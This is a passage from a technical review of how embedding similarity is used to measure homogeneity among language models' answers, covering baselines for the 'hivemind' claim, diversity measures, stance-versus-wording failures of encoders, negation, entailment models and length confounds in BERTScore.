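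They first reproduced the original baseline by sampling 500 pairs of answers to different requests. For example, a blurb for an invented religion might be paired with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The median similarity was about 0.11, and 0.8 was at the 99.95th percentile. But any two competent answers to the same question, whether from people or models, will be more similar than this baseline because they share a topic. Two people writing about oxygen will use many of the same words even if they disagree.

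A more demanding baseline compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. For example, one metaphor might describe time as a river and another as a thief. Both answer the same request, in the same language and at about the same length, but they are clearly different answers. To collect such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers by idea in two ways.

The geometric method used only the embeddings. For each of the 50 requests, a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN searched for dense groups of answers. If it found fewer than three groups or more than ten, or left more than half of the answers ungrouped, a second algorithm divided them into exactly five. Schaeffer and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose two answers fell in different groups. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.723.

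This procedure is partly circular, as they acknowledge, because the groups come from the same embeddings as the similarities. It also relied on the second algorithm for 34 of the 50 requests, and an algorithm set to make five groups will make five even if the answers contain only one idea. Some same-idea pairs would then count as different-idea pairs and push the median up. The median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728 with three or eight groups instead of five, which suggests that the choice of five matters little but doesn't show that the groups correspond to distinct ideas.

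In the other procedure, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and assigned each answer to one core idea, without seeing any embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.703. The two procedures have little in common, so their close agreement is good evidence for a floor of about 0.7.

| Pairs used as the baseline | Requests | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
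|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to different requests | 50 | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 50 | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 15 | 0.703 | 20% |

Two answers with a similarity of 0.75 look very alike when compared with answers to unrelated requests, but their similarity is only slightly above the median for answers that express different ideas. How a reader interprets the number therefore depends on the baseline. The original baseline, answers to unrelated requests, made almost any two answers to the same request look like evidence of a hivemind.

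Even with the better baseline, a researcher who wants a similarity cut-off needs a separate one for each request. Under the text labels, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one request to 0.81 for another. Two answers with a similarity of 0.75 may well share an idea on the first request, but on the second they are less similar than answers with different ideas usually are.

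The different-idea baseline might also be too high. If all models write in a similar style, that style raises the similarity between answers that express different ideas, and the baseline then includes some of the homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues were trying to detect. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by comparing answers to different requests. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs from one model and 0.109 for pairs from two models, so a shared style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. It could still add some when the topic is the same.

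Answers written by people would help to settle that, but neither group has them. They matter more for the paper's larger claim, that models could narrow human expression, because testing it requires knowing how varied human answers are. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might choose that metaphor about as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers on three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use the pilot as a baseline.

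### What is left of the effect

Prompting alone doesn't account for all of the similarity. In an additional run, Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a word-selection method meant to increase variety, and reported that 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the table's figures of 20% for pairs with different labelled ideas and 32% for pairs from different clusters. The original pairs pass the threshold about three times as often as the first group and about twice as often as the second. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this as a real effect, though smaller than the original baseline suggested.

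A little arithmetic gives a sense of its size. The original pairs are a mixture of pairs that share an idea and pairs that don't. Let p be the share that do, and suppose, generously, that all of them pass 0.8:

0.612 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.20

This gives p = 0.52, and using 0.32 instead of 0.20 gives 0.43. If fewer of the same-idea pairs passed, p would be larger. So if the figures are comparable, at least two-fifths of the pairs repeat an idea, which is a lot for requests that allow almost any answer.

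These figures are only roughly comparable. The 61.2% describes pairs of answers from one model, while the baseline mixes answers from 43 models, so nearly all of its pairs come from two different models. A model's own habits of wording could push the similarity between its answers above 0.8 even when the answers don't share an idea. It is also unclear whether the 61.2% counts individual pairs, as the original text states, or averages per request, as the caption suggests.

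The remaining gap is therefore mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. The numbers are less striking for convergence between models, which Jiang and colleagues consider the more serious problem. Their average similarities for pairs of models start at 0.71, which is about the floor set by answers with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the averages and the floor cover different sets of models, but it suggests that the least similar pairs have little similarity left to explain. The pairs at 0.82 are still well above the floor.

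Cosine similarity is also unreliable for judging individual pairs. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence without the threshold. For each request, they found the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers were more similar to each other than to any other model's, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the count expected if a model's identity made no difference. A random draw of 50 answers misses any given model with a probability of 0.125, so on average it contains answers from 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what count a diverse set of models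 would produce.

### One river and many small streams

The claim about two clusters of time metaphors is easier to test, because it concerns the content of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, 50 each, on time and eleven other topics. A two-dimensional plot like the original captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and encoder, so groups that look like one on such a plot may be far apart in the remaining dimensions.

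They then ran three clustering methods on much fuller versions of the embeddings. The methods found 22 to 41, 6 to 17 and 4 to 23 clusters per topic, respectively. On the time metaphors from the original 43 models, they found 42, 5 and 4. These counts depend heavily on the settings. With coarser settings, two of the methods returned exactly two clusters on the original data. On samples cut to the size of the new collection, those two methods found between one and three. The clustering results alone would be a weak reason to reject the original description.

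The text of the answers gives better evidence. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compares time to, again without embeddings. In the new collection, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original collection, 90.2% of the 2,150 answers used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving or a tapestry. As a check, a separate copy of the model labelled 100 answers from each collection without seeing the first set of labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones.

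So the second cluster is one of many small minorities. Much of the variety also comes from a few models. Five of the 15 models sometimes listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 things that time was compared to appeared only in those lists. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarize such shares with an effective number, the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

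effective number = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of the i-th metaphor, and two equally common metaphors give a value of 2. Counting every metaphor in the menus gives 6.23 for the new collection, because the many rare metaphors add up even though the river dominates. Counting only the answers that settled on one metaphor gives 1.86. Jiang and colleagues were wrong about the two clusters, but the correction hardly makes the models look more original, since these single-metaphor answers are more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute the concentration.

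They do dispute that time is a typical topic. Of their twelve topics, time had the highest average similarity within a model, 0.854, and food had the lowest, 0.741. When Claude Fable 5 assigned one core idea to each answer, the most common idea covered 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature. Jiang and colleagues had warned in their limitations that the river and weaver example might oversimplify and that embeddings might miss some kinds of creative variation.

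### Measures of spread and the rewording test

An average similarity says how tightly answers are packed together, but not in how many ways they vary. Schaeffer and colleagues use several measures to separate these. Rao's quadratic entropy, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1982, is the average distance over all pairs in a set of K answers, counting each answer's zero distance from itself:

Q = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cosine similarity of answers i and j)

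Effective rank is about directions. It starts from the independent directions in which the embeddings vary and the share of the total variance along each one, then applies the effective-number formula to those shares. If two directions carry half of the variance each, the effective rank is 2. If one carries 90% and the other 10%, it is 1.38. (Participation ratio, a similar measure, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and gives 2 and 1.22.)

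The two kinds of measure can contradict each other, though a researcher could report either as "diversity". Within a single model, the answers about time are the least diverse among the twelve topics by Rao's measure but the second most diverse by effective rank. They stay close to the image of a river, but the small differences among them point in many directions.

Rao's measure has the advantage that it splits exactly into a part within models and a part between them:

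Q(all answers) = average Q within each model + spread of the models' average embeddings

Across the twelve topics, the total spread was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and the remaining 0.150, or 44%, was between models. The between-model part would be close to zero if all models drew answers from the same distribution. For the topic of time, it was 0.157 out of 0.301, slightly more than half, although most of the answers in every case were about rivers. So the models do differ, but some of the difference must come from how they develop the metaphor or how long their answers are, rather than from which metaphor they choose.

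Schaeffer and colleagues also used these measures to test a practical conclusion of the original paper. Jiang and colleagues had argued that developers need to fix the repetition in training, without relying on users, because min-p left most of it in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, and that the human ratings collected by min-p's own developers don't show that it increases diversity. A provider could also change the instructions a model receives, with no effort from the user.

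The team therefore tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on the same 15 models and twelve topics. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of all answers together rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and Rao's measure rose from 0.341 to 0.443. Answers to this prompt were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so longer answers can't explain the increase. On Rao's measure, though, the models' average answers moved no further apart under four of the five rewordings. The gain came from more variety within each model's answers.

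The number of ideas rose by only about a fifth, while the other measure nearly tripled. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers per topic by core idea, for the original wording and two of the rewordings. The effective number of ideas went from 3.34 with the original wording to 3.99 with the poet and 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the obvious metaphor. Neither increase was statistically significant.

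The poet prompt may have changed the ideas as well as the wording. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify. An idea only counted if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it, and the share of answers that fitted no such idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. If the poet prompt produced dozens of metaphors that each appeared once or twice, this procedure would have missed the variety it was meant to detect. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

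Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for looking at training. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, they followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. The average distance between the models' answers was 0.252 after they learned to imitate example answers, and fell to 0.172 after the next stage, in which they learned which of two answers people prefer. Training therefore seems to contribute to convergence, at least for these two models, which the same institute developed. This doesn't establish whether a different kind of training would reverse it.

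### Shared meaning, different form

Qiu and colleagues mainly wanted to know in which respects models are alike. They gave 18 models 279 requests from the same collection that Jiang and colleagues had built, and compared the answers on 25 measures, from embedding similarity to the use of bullet points. To put all of these on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

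D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to the same request, D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same request, and D_random is the distance between answers paired at random across requests and models. N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as a single model's own, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905, the highest of the 25 measures.

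| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap of words and phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The part about different words is well supported. Answers from the same model nearly always match in whether they use headers or end with an offer of further help, while answers from two different models often don't.

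The first half depends more on the baseline. D_random uses answers to unrelated requests, much like the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Embeddings respond strongly to topic, so random pairs lie very far apart and any two answers on one topic look close by comparison. Leaving out the random pairs changes the order of the three measures. Dividing the distance between models by the distance within a model gives 1.74 for whole-answer embeddings, 1.22 for sentence matching and 1.12 for word overlap, so embeddings show the most separation. This ratio is also flawed, because word-overlap distances are already near their maximum of 1 and have little room to grow. Qiu and colleagues recognize the problem with random pairs for measures that don't depend on the request, and recommend reading N only as a relative ranking.

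Their comparison over time avoids this problem by using the distances themselves. They took one model a year, from 2024 to 2026, from each of five families of openly released models. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which makes the answers look increasingly similar, but the sentence-matching distance for the same answers rose by 9.6%. The models' sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the causes of both changes are unclear.

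Both measures use the same encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. One embeds each answer as a whole. The other embeds each sentence separately, matches it to its closest counterpart in the other answer, and combines the average similarities from both directions. To test which measure better matches readers' impressions, Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Ratings of similarity in meaning correlated 0.417 with whole-answer embedding similarity and 0.606 with sentence matching. With only 90 pairs, the size of that gap is uncertain, but it suggests that representing a long answer as one vector loses information that the encoder could have used. It also gives more weight to the finding that models are growing apart in their details.

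Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with ratings of form (layout, structure and tone), with a correlation of 0.140. This suits anyone who wants a measure that ignores presentation, but not anyone who wants to detect it. The feature people noticed most was whether both answers used lists.

The answers in one of the original pairs had a high embedding similarity, 0.852, even though their definitions cannot both be right. Both responded to a request for an example of a linear graph, a set of points joined in a line. The first answer correctly states that the two end points have one connection each and the others have two. The second gives every point two connections, which describes a closed ring, but then offers a line as its example. Three raters gave the pair 4, 3 and 2 out of 5 for similarity of meaning.

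## Opposite opinions in nearly the same words

One pair of conflicting definitions can't show how often an encoder places opposing texts close together. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this on a large scale using people's votes. The paper is about online deliberation, in which people write short statements about a public issue and vote on one another's statements. If the embeddings of two statements were close together only when the same person would endorse both, a program could form discussion groups or predict votes from the text alone.

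Blair and colleagues call this property preferential similarity. The more a person agrees with a text, the closer it should be to what that person wrote. Encoders mostly learn semantic similarity, which is closeness in topic and general meaning. A large preferential distance is nearly the same as disagreement, though people can also vote against a statement because they find it badly worded.

One of the paper's examples starts from a statement that something "should be legal" and that religion has "no place in politics" in a free society. A second version changes only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A third keeps the original opinion but rewords it, calling for secular legislation as a condition of true freedom. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed opinion a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original and the reworded one 0.82, so the opposite opinion is closer to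 the original (distance 0.13) than the same opinion in different words (0.18).

The reworded version omits the claim that the thing in question should be legal, which may account for a little of its extra distance.

### Stance and wording in one cosine

To explain the result, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two parts. They assume that, for a given topic, a small set of directions in the space carries people's stance. Everything else in the embedding, such as vocabulary, style and tone, lies in directions perpendicular to those. Write a for the participant's own text and x for another statement, with subscripts S for the stance part and W for the rest, called wording here for short. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is just their product:

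a · x = (a_S + a_W) · (x_S + x_W) = a_S · x_S + a_W · x_W

The two mixed terms vanish because the product of perpendicular vectors is zero. Now take two statements, p, which shares the participant's stance, and n, which opposes it. Cosine similarity ranks them correctly if p scores higher, and the margin between them also splits in two:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_W · (p_W − n_W)

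The first term is the advantage p gains from its stance, and the second is what it gains or loses through its wording. Cosine similarity adds the two. In this invented example, stance accounts for 8% of the squared length of the participant's vector and wording for 92%.

| Statement compared with the participant's | Stance part | Wording part | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stance, different words | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
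| Opposite stance, same words | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Opposite stance, very different words | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Completely reversing the stance lowers the similarity by only 0.16. Copying the participant's words raises the opponent's similarity by 0.18 from the first row to the second, which is enough to give the opponent the higher score.

The third row is probably closer to ordinary debate, where people on opposite sides tend to use different words. For example, opponents of abortion write about the unborn child, and supporters about a woman's choice. The like-minded statement now scores 0.35 higher, with 0.16 coming from stance and 0.19 from wording. Cosine similarity would have ranked these two statements correctly even if the encoder had recorded nothing about stance. So a researcher who checks an encoder only on ordinary text can't tell whether it encodes stance or only the vocabulary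 that goes with it.

### Votes and constructed triplets

The encoders look moderately good on ordinary text. Blair and colleagues gathered 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements, on subjects from abortion to Brexit. Five datasets came from Polis and three from Remesh, two platforms where participants vote on each other's statements. The other three came from surveys in which people wrote an opinion and then rated statements written by a language model. For the two platforms, the team sorted the statements people had voted on into fifths by similarity to the voter's own text. With all four encoders, approval rose with each step toward greater similarity, and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

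A stricter test uses triplets. Each triplet contains a text written by a participant, a statement the participant rated higher, and one they rated lower. The encoder is right if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text. Guessing would give 50%. The best of the 25 existing encoders in the comparison, sentence-T5-XL, got 65.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which both sides used in the dispute over homogeneity, got 59.3%.

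To separate stance from wording, the team had GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements in two ways. One version was meant to reverse the conclusion while keeping nearly all the words, and the other to keep the conclusion while sharing as few words as possible with the original. This produced 875 triplets, which the paper calls hard triplets.

| Encoder | Accuracy on natural triplets | Accuracy on constructed triplets |
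|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

BGE-large's accuracy of 6.3% is far worse than guessing, because it means the model placed the opposite opinion closer 94% of the time. The encoders' scores differ widely on this test but are within eight points of one another on natural text, so scores on natural text are a poor predictor of this failure.

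The experiment can't establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the signal on natural data comes "almost entirely" from features that merely accompany people's preferences. The constructed triplets show that a large difference in wording outweighs a reversal of stance, but they don't show how much stance contributes when the wording differs less. In the invented table, the encoder fails on the constructed case, but stance accounts for nearly half of the margin in the ordinary one. The constructed triplets are also extreme. In training examples that GPT-4o wrote to the same instructions, the original and reversed statements shared on average 70% of their combined vocabulary, while the original and reworded statements shared only 12%.

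Two language models rarely give nearly identical answers with opposite verdicts, so these accuracies don't carry over directly to comparisons of models' answers, but the underlying mechanism does. DeepSeek-R1's formulaic statements about Taiwan differ from other models' answers in both position and vocabulary, which makes the disagreement easy to detect with an embedding distance. Disagreement would be much harder to detect if a model gave the usual facts and arguments in the usual words but reached the opposite conclusion. Such cases may become more common if models have converged on similar phrasing, as the work on homogeneity suggests.

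Telling the encoder what to look for doesn't reliably help. Two of the encoders that Blair and colleagues tested accept an instruction along with the text. When instructed to find statements with the same stance and underlying values, they scored 53.8% and 52.7% on the natural triplets, the two lowest results among all the encoders. The first scored exactly the same with a standard instruction for web search. INSTRUCTOR, the encoder in the audit of DeepSeek and Meta, also accepts instructions, but it wasn't tested and might respond better.

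### Adding a "not"

Negation can reverse a claim while changing only a word or two. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. GTE-large, an encoder from Alibaba, gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.86 and the negation 0.95. Of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase and one scored them equally.

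The polar bear example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Cao ran the same comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Among pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 for similarity, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time on average. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. So these encoders place a sentence's negation roughly as close to it as a loose match. The word "not" does affect the embeddings, but it has less weight than a reader would give it.

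A test on language models' answers provides similar evidence. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, used GTE-large to embed a model's response, the reference answer and a negated version of the reference answer. The response and the reference answer were the most similar pair, as they should be, but the reference answer and its negation came second. The test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

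The same benchmark includes a larger test, in which a program decides whether a medical answer supports a reference statement, contradicts it or does neither. GTE-large was right 23.4% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. The comparison is a little unfair, because one cosine similarity doesn't map naturally onto three labels. A text that contradicts the reference can easily score higher than an unrelated one, so no pair of cut-offs would put the labels in the right order.

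### Training on opposites

Blair and colleagues' first fix is to train the encoder on the kind of triplet it gets wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of about 2,000 political and social issues, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions in the two ways described above. Training uses the usual contrastive loss, with the reversed statement as the only negative and a temperature of 1. The loss falls as the original opinion's similarity to the statement with the same stance increases relative to its similarity to the reversed one.

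The paper includes a proof of why this should help. Suppose a scorer could multiply the wording term by a weight λ, where λ = 1 is ordinary cosine similarity. In the invented table, the margin between the first two rows would be 0.16 − 0.18λ, so any λ below 0.89 would rank them correctly. Under the theorem, if wording favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the stance parts are, then every λ in the range 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. This is because the expected loss is already rising at λ = 0 and, since it is convex in λ, keeps rising up to λ = 1.

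But this holds only for triplets in which wording misleads. In ordinary debate, wording often helps, so training the encoder to rely on it less could have made it worse there. Instead, sentence-T5-XL improved slightly on the natural triplets, from 65.2% to 68.6%, and rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on the constructed ones. The training used 750 triplets and took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

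About half of that second gain, the improvement on real votes, seems to come simply from training on political opinions, rather than from how the triplets were constructed. Training on triplets in which stance and wording went together, as they do in ordinary text, still raised accuracy on natural data to 67.0%, though accuracy on the constructed triplets reached only 59.3%. Two older encoders that other researchers had trained to recognize stance or contradiction scored 58.5% and 57.2% on the natural triplets, below the untrained sentence-T5-XL.

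The fix is also only partial. Accuracy on the constructed triplets rose from 6.3% to 32.8% for BGE-large and from 8.2% to 27.4% for all-mpnet-base, so both still placed the opposite opinion closer most of the time. Even sentence-T5-XL gets the religion example right only narrowly, scoring the reworded opinion 0.81 and the reversed one 0.79. GPT-4o sorted 913 of the trained encoder's remaining errors on real votes and attributed 61% to surface similarity. It attributed another 20.5% to participants writing too little to reveal a preference, which no encoder could fix.

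### Projecting with votes

The second repair leaves the encoder frozen and changes how the distance is computed. Blair and colleagues used people's votes on a topic to learn a table of weights, L, that turns each embedding into only 20 numbers. They then predicted that a person would prefer whichever statement lay closer in this smaller space:

predicted agreement = −‖L(a) − L(x)‖²

Because L is learned from votes, it keeps the directions that separate approval from disapproval and can drop the rest.

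This worked better than retraining the encoder. Accuracy averaged 77.6% on the natural triplets and 81.1% on the constructed ones, although L was never fitted to constructed triplets. In the religion example, the reworded opinion now scores 0.99 and the reversed one −0.74. Blair and colleagues also varied the size of the projection. Even when it reduced each text to a single number, accuracy on natural triplets was 70.1%, higher than the retrained encoder achieved with its full embedding.

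A linear projection can't add information that the embedding lacks, so the frozen encoder's embeddings must already have contained a good deal about stance. Cosine similarity obscures it by weighting every direction equally. Cao reached a similar conclusion by keeping the encoders frozen and giving more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations. On a harder benchmark of negations and antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about two points, so the improvement depended heavily on the choice of training examples.

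Projection also makes the distances match people's opinions more closely. In one of the abortion surveys, where participants rated statements from 0 to 6, the rank correlation between those ratings and similarity was 0.415 for the original encoder, 0.544 after retraining and 0.721 after projection. Projection helped less in a survey about how chatbots should use personal information to adapt to users, where the three correlations were 0.254, 0.385 and 0.331.

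### What the repairs cost

Projection loses part of the advantage of a judge-free metric because an auditor would first have to collect judgements. Deliberation platforms already have votes, but nobody has voted on the answers that eight language models have just given to a new question. Blair and colleagues found that about 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to beat the retrained encoder, with little further gain beyond about 1,000. An audit with 100 questions on a single theme might therefore need only 50 comparisons. An audit with 100 unrelated questions could need 5,000, and having people read the answers might then be no more work.

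The projection also depends on who votes, because it learns whatever divides that group on that topic. If the voters all share an assumption, their votes contain no information about it, and two models that disagree about it might end up close together.

The retrained encoder needs no votes, and once trained it takes as little compute and is as repeatable as any other encoder. It needs no judge in use, but GPT-4o decided during training what counts as the opposite of an opinion. GPT-4o also wrote the constructed test, so some of the 80% could reflect agreement with GPT-4o's habits. Blair and colleagues checked this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the training triplets instead, and accuracy on GPT-4o's test was 80.3%. Occasional mistakes by the model writing the triplets do limited harm. Swapping the labels in 10% of the triplets lowered accuracy to 77.1%, though swapping 30% lowered it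 to 64.1%.

Another drawback is that the encoder may not generalize to longer, more qualified answers. The training opinions average about 25 words and take a clear position on public policy, while a chatbot's answer might run to 400 words and include three caveats. The encoder would also be a poor choice for studying framing, because it has learned to disregard the differences in wording that researchers would need to measure.

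### Entailment models

An alternative is to use a model trained to recognize contradiction. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists three tools for deciding whether two outputs mean the same thing: embeddings, LLM judges and entailment models. An entailment model takes two texts together and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the first text implies the second, contradiction if the first rules out the second, and neutral if it does neither. In the congestion charge example, the model ought to label "the city should bring in the charge" and "the city should not bring in the charge" a contradiction, however many words they share.

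The best-known use of these models with chatbots is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. Researchers ask one model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree in meaning. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) explains that two answers go into the same group only if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. In the simplest version, the score is the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, the same quantity that underlies the effective number of metaphors.

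If all ten answers say that the capital of France is Paris, the score is 0, even if the wording differs. If seven say Paris and three say Madrid, the score is 0.61. A researcher could pool answers from two models, group them in the same way, and check whether the two models' answers fall into different groups.

Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other. A longer answer may imply a shorter one without the reverse being true, as with "Paris, on the Seine" and "Paris", so two answers can be separated whether they contradict each other or one just omits a detail. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that entailment models are highly sensitive to small changes in wording and to additional correct information. The contradiction label would be more useful for measuring disagreement than the absence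 of entailment, but semantic entropy doesn't use it separately.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, which suggests that it tends to treat conflicting answers as equivalent. Entailment models tend to make the opposite error, treating answers that agree as different. They gave an average score of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence to the same effect.

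The two numbers aren't on the same scale, and an average of 0.91 is a problem only if answers that agree don't score much higher. Still, using a fixed similarity cut-off to decide what is true can be risky. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, marks an answer as correct when its cosine similarity to a reference answer passes a threshold. At any threshold below about 0.9, many answers with the wrong fact could pass.

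Entailment models are also slower, since they have to run on every pair of answers, and more limited in the text they can process. The medical test described earlier included a widely used entailment model, RoBERTa-large-MNLI, which was right 27.0% of the time, hardly better than the encoder's 23.4%. RoBERTa wasn't designed for texts of more than 512 tokens, so the team had to split longer answers. GPT-4o scored 59.9% as a judge. A model trained for the task on about 13,700 examples scored 89.8%, although GPT-4o had helped produce those examples.

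Hoche and colleagues tried to combine the encoder's speed with a better sense of what counts as the same answer. Their encoder reads the question along with each answer, and they trained it on repeated answers by a small Llama model to factual questions. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Training then pulled pairs of correct answers together and pushed correct and incorrect ones apart. When the team put this encoder into existing uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, it improved the results in 120 of 126 settings. The best version could tell right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.)

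Here again, a language model supplied the labels before the judge-free scoring began. The training method also requires each question to have one correct answer, so that any two correct answers agree. Questions about policy or values, such as whether a city should charge drivers, have no such answer, so the method can't produce labels for disagreements about them.

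## Length and style in Reddit answers and legal clauses

Researchers can't mark an opinion right or wrong, but they can compare a model's answers to open questions with those people post online. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) took questions from AskReddit, a Reddit forum, such as what the least stressful job is or whether money buys happiness. Five openly released models of similar size answered each question in under 50 words. The team dropped every question on which any model had refused or mentioned being an AI, which left 11,528 questions with a median of 14 human replies.

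They embedded all the answers and replies, and averaged each answer's cosine similarity to the replies under the same question. For a noise floor, they compared those replies with the same model's answer to a different question. This shuffling doesn't change the answers' length or style, so a general difference in either can't explain a gap between real and shuffled pairs. With the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet), similarity averaged about 0.29 for real pairs and 0.05 for shuffled ones.

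To say how large such a gap is, they used Cohen's d. For paired scores like these, it is

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Krishnappa and colleagues found a d of about 2 for the gap in cosine similarity between real and shuffled answers. A gap that averages 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, for example, gives a d of 2. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the real answer then scores higher than the shuffled one on about 98% of questions, so cosine similarity very reliably shows whether an answer belongs to its question. Between any two of the five models, d was below 0.1, so one model would score higher than another on at most 54% of questions, close to a coin toss.

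### A ranking that followed length

BERTScore, another common measure, seemed to separate the models better. For each token in an answer, it finds the most similar token in a human reply, then averages those similarities to get the answer's precision. Krishnappa and colleagues kept the score for the best-matching reply. The largest d between two models was 0.63, which would mean one model scoring higher on about 74% of questions.

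| Model | Average words per answer | BERTScore precision | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.867 | 0.288 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.864 | 0.290 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.852 | 0.286 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 0.848 | 0.287 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.848 | 0.292 |

Ranking by precision gives the same order as ranking from shortest to longest. Precision falls by about 0.0009 for each extra word, and a straight line with that slope passes within about 0.0005 of all five averages. This is probably because a short answer has few tokens, and one of the many replies usually has a close match for each of them, while a longer answer has more tokens without a close match.

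To adjust for length, the team pooled the scores of all five models, 57,640 in total, and fitted one line that predicts an answer's score from its word count. They subtracted the prediction from each score and recalculated d from what remained. The largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The adjustment doesn't remove every difference, because d for MoverScore, a related word-matching measure, fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

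A pooled line can remove too much, though. If Qwen's answers were better as well as shorter, adjusting with that line would remove the whole advantage as if it were due to length. Krishnappa and colleagues rightly rejected fitting a separate line for each model, which would remove every difference in the models' averages. A compromise is to estimate the slope only by comparing answers of different lengths from the same model, then use it to adjust all the scores. If the gap between models remained, length would be a poor explanation for it.

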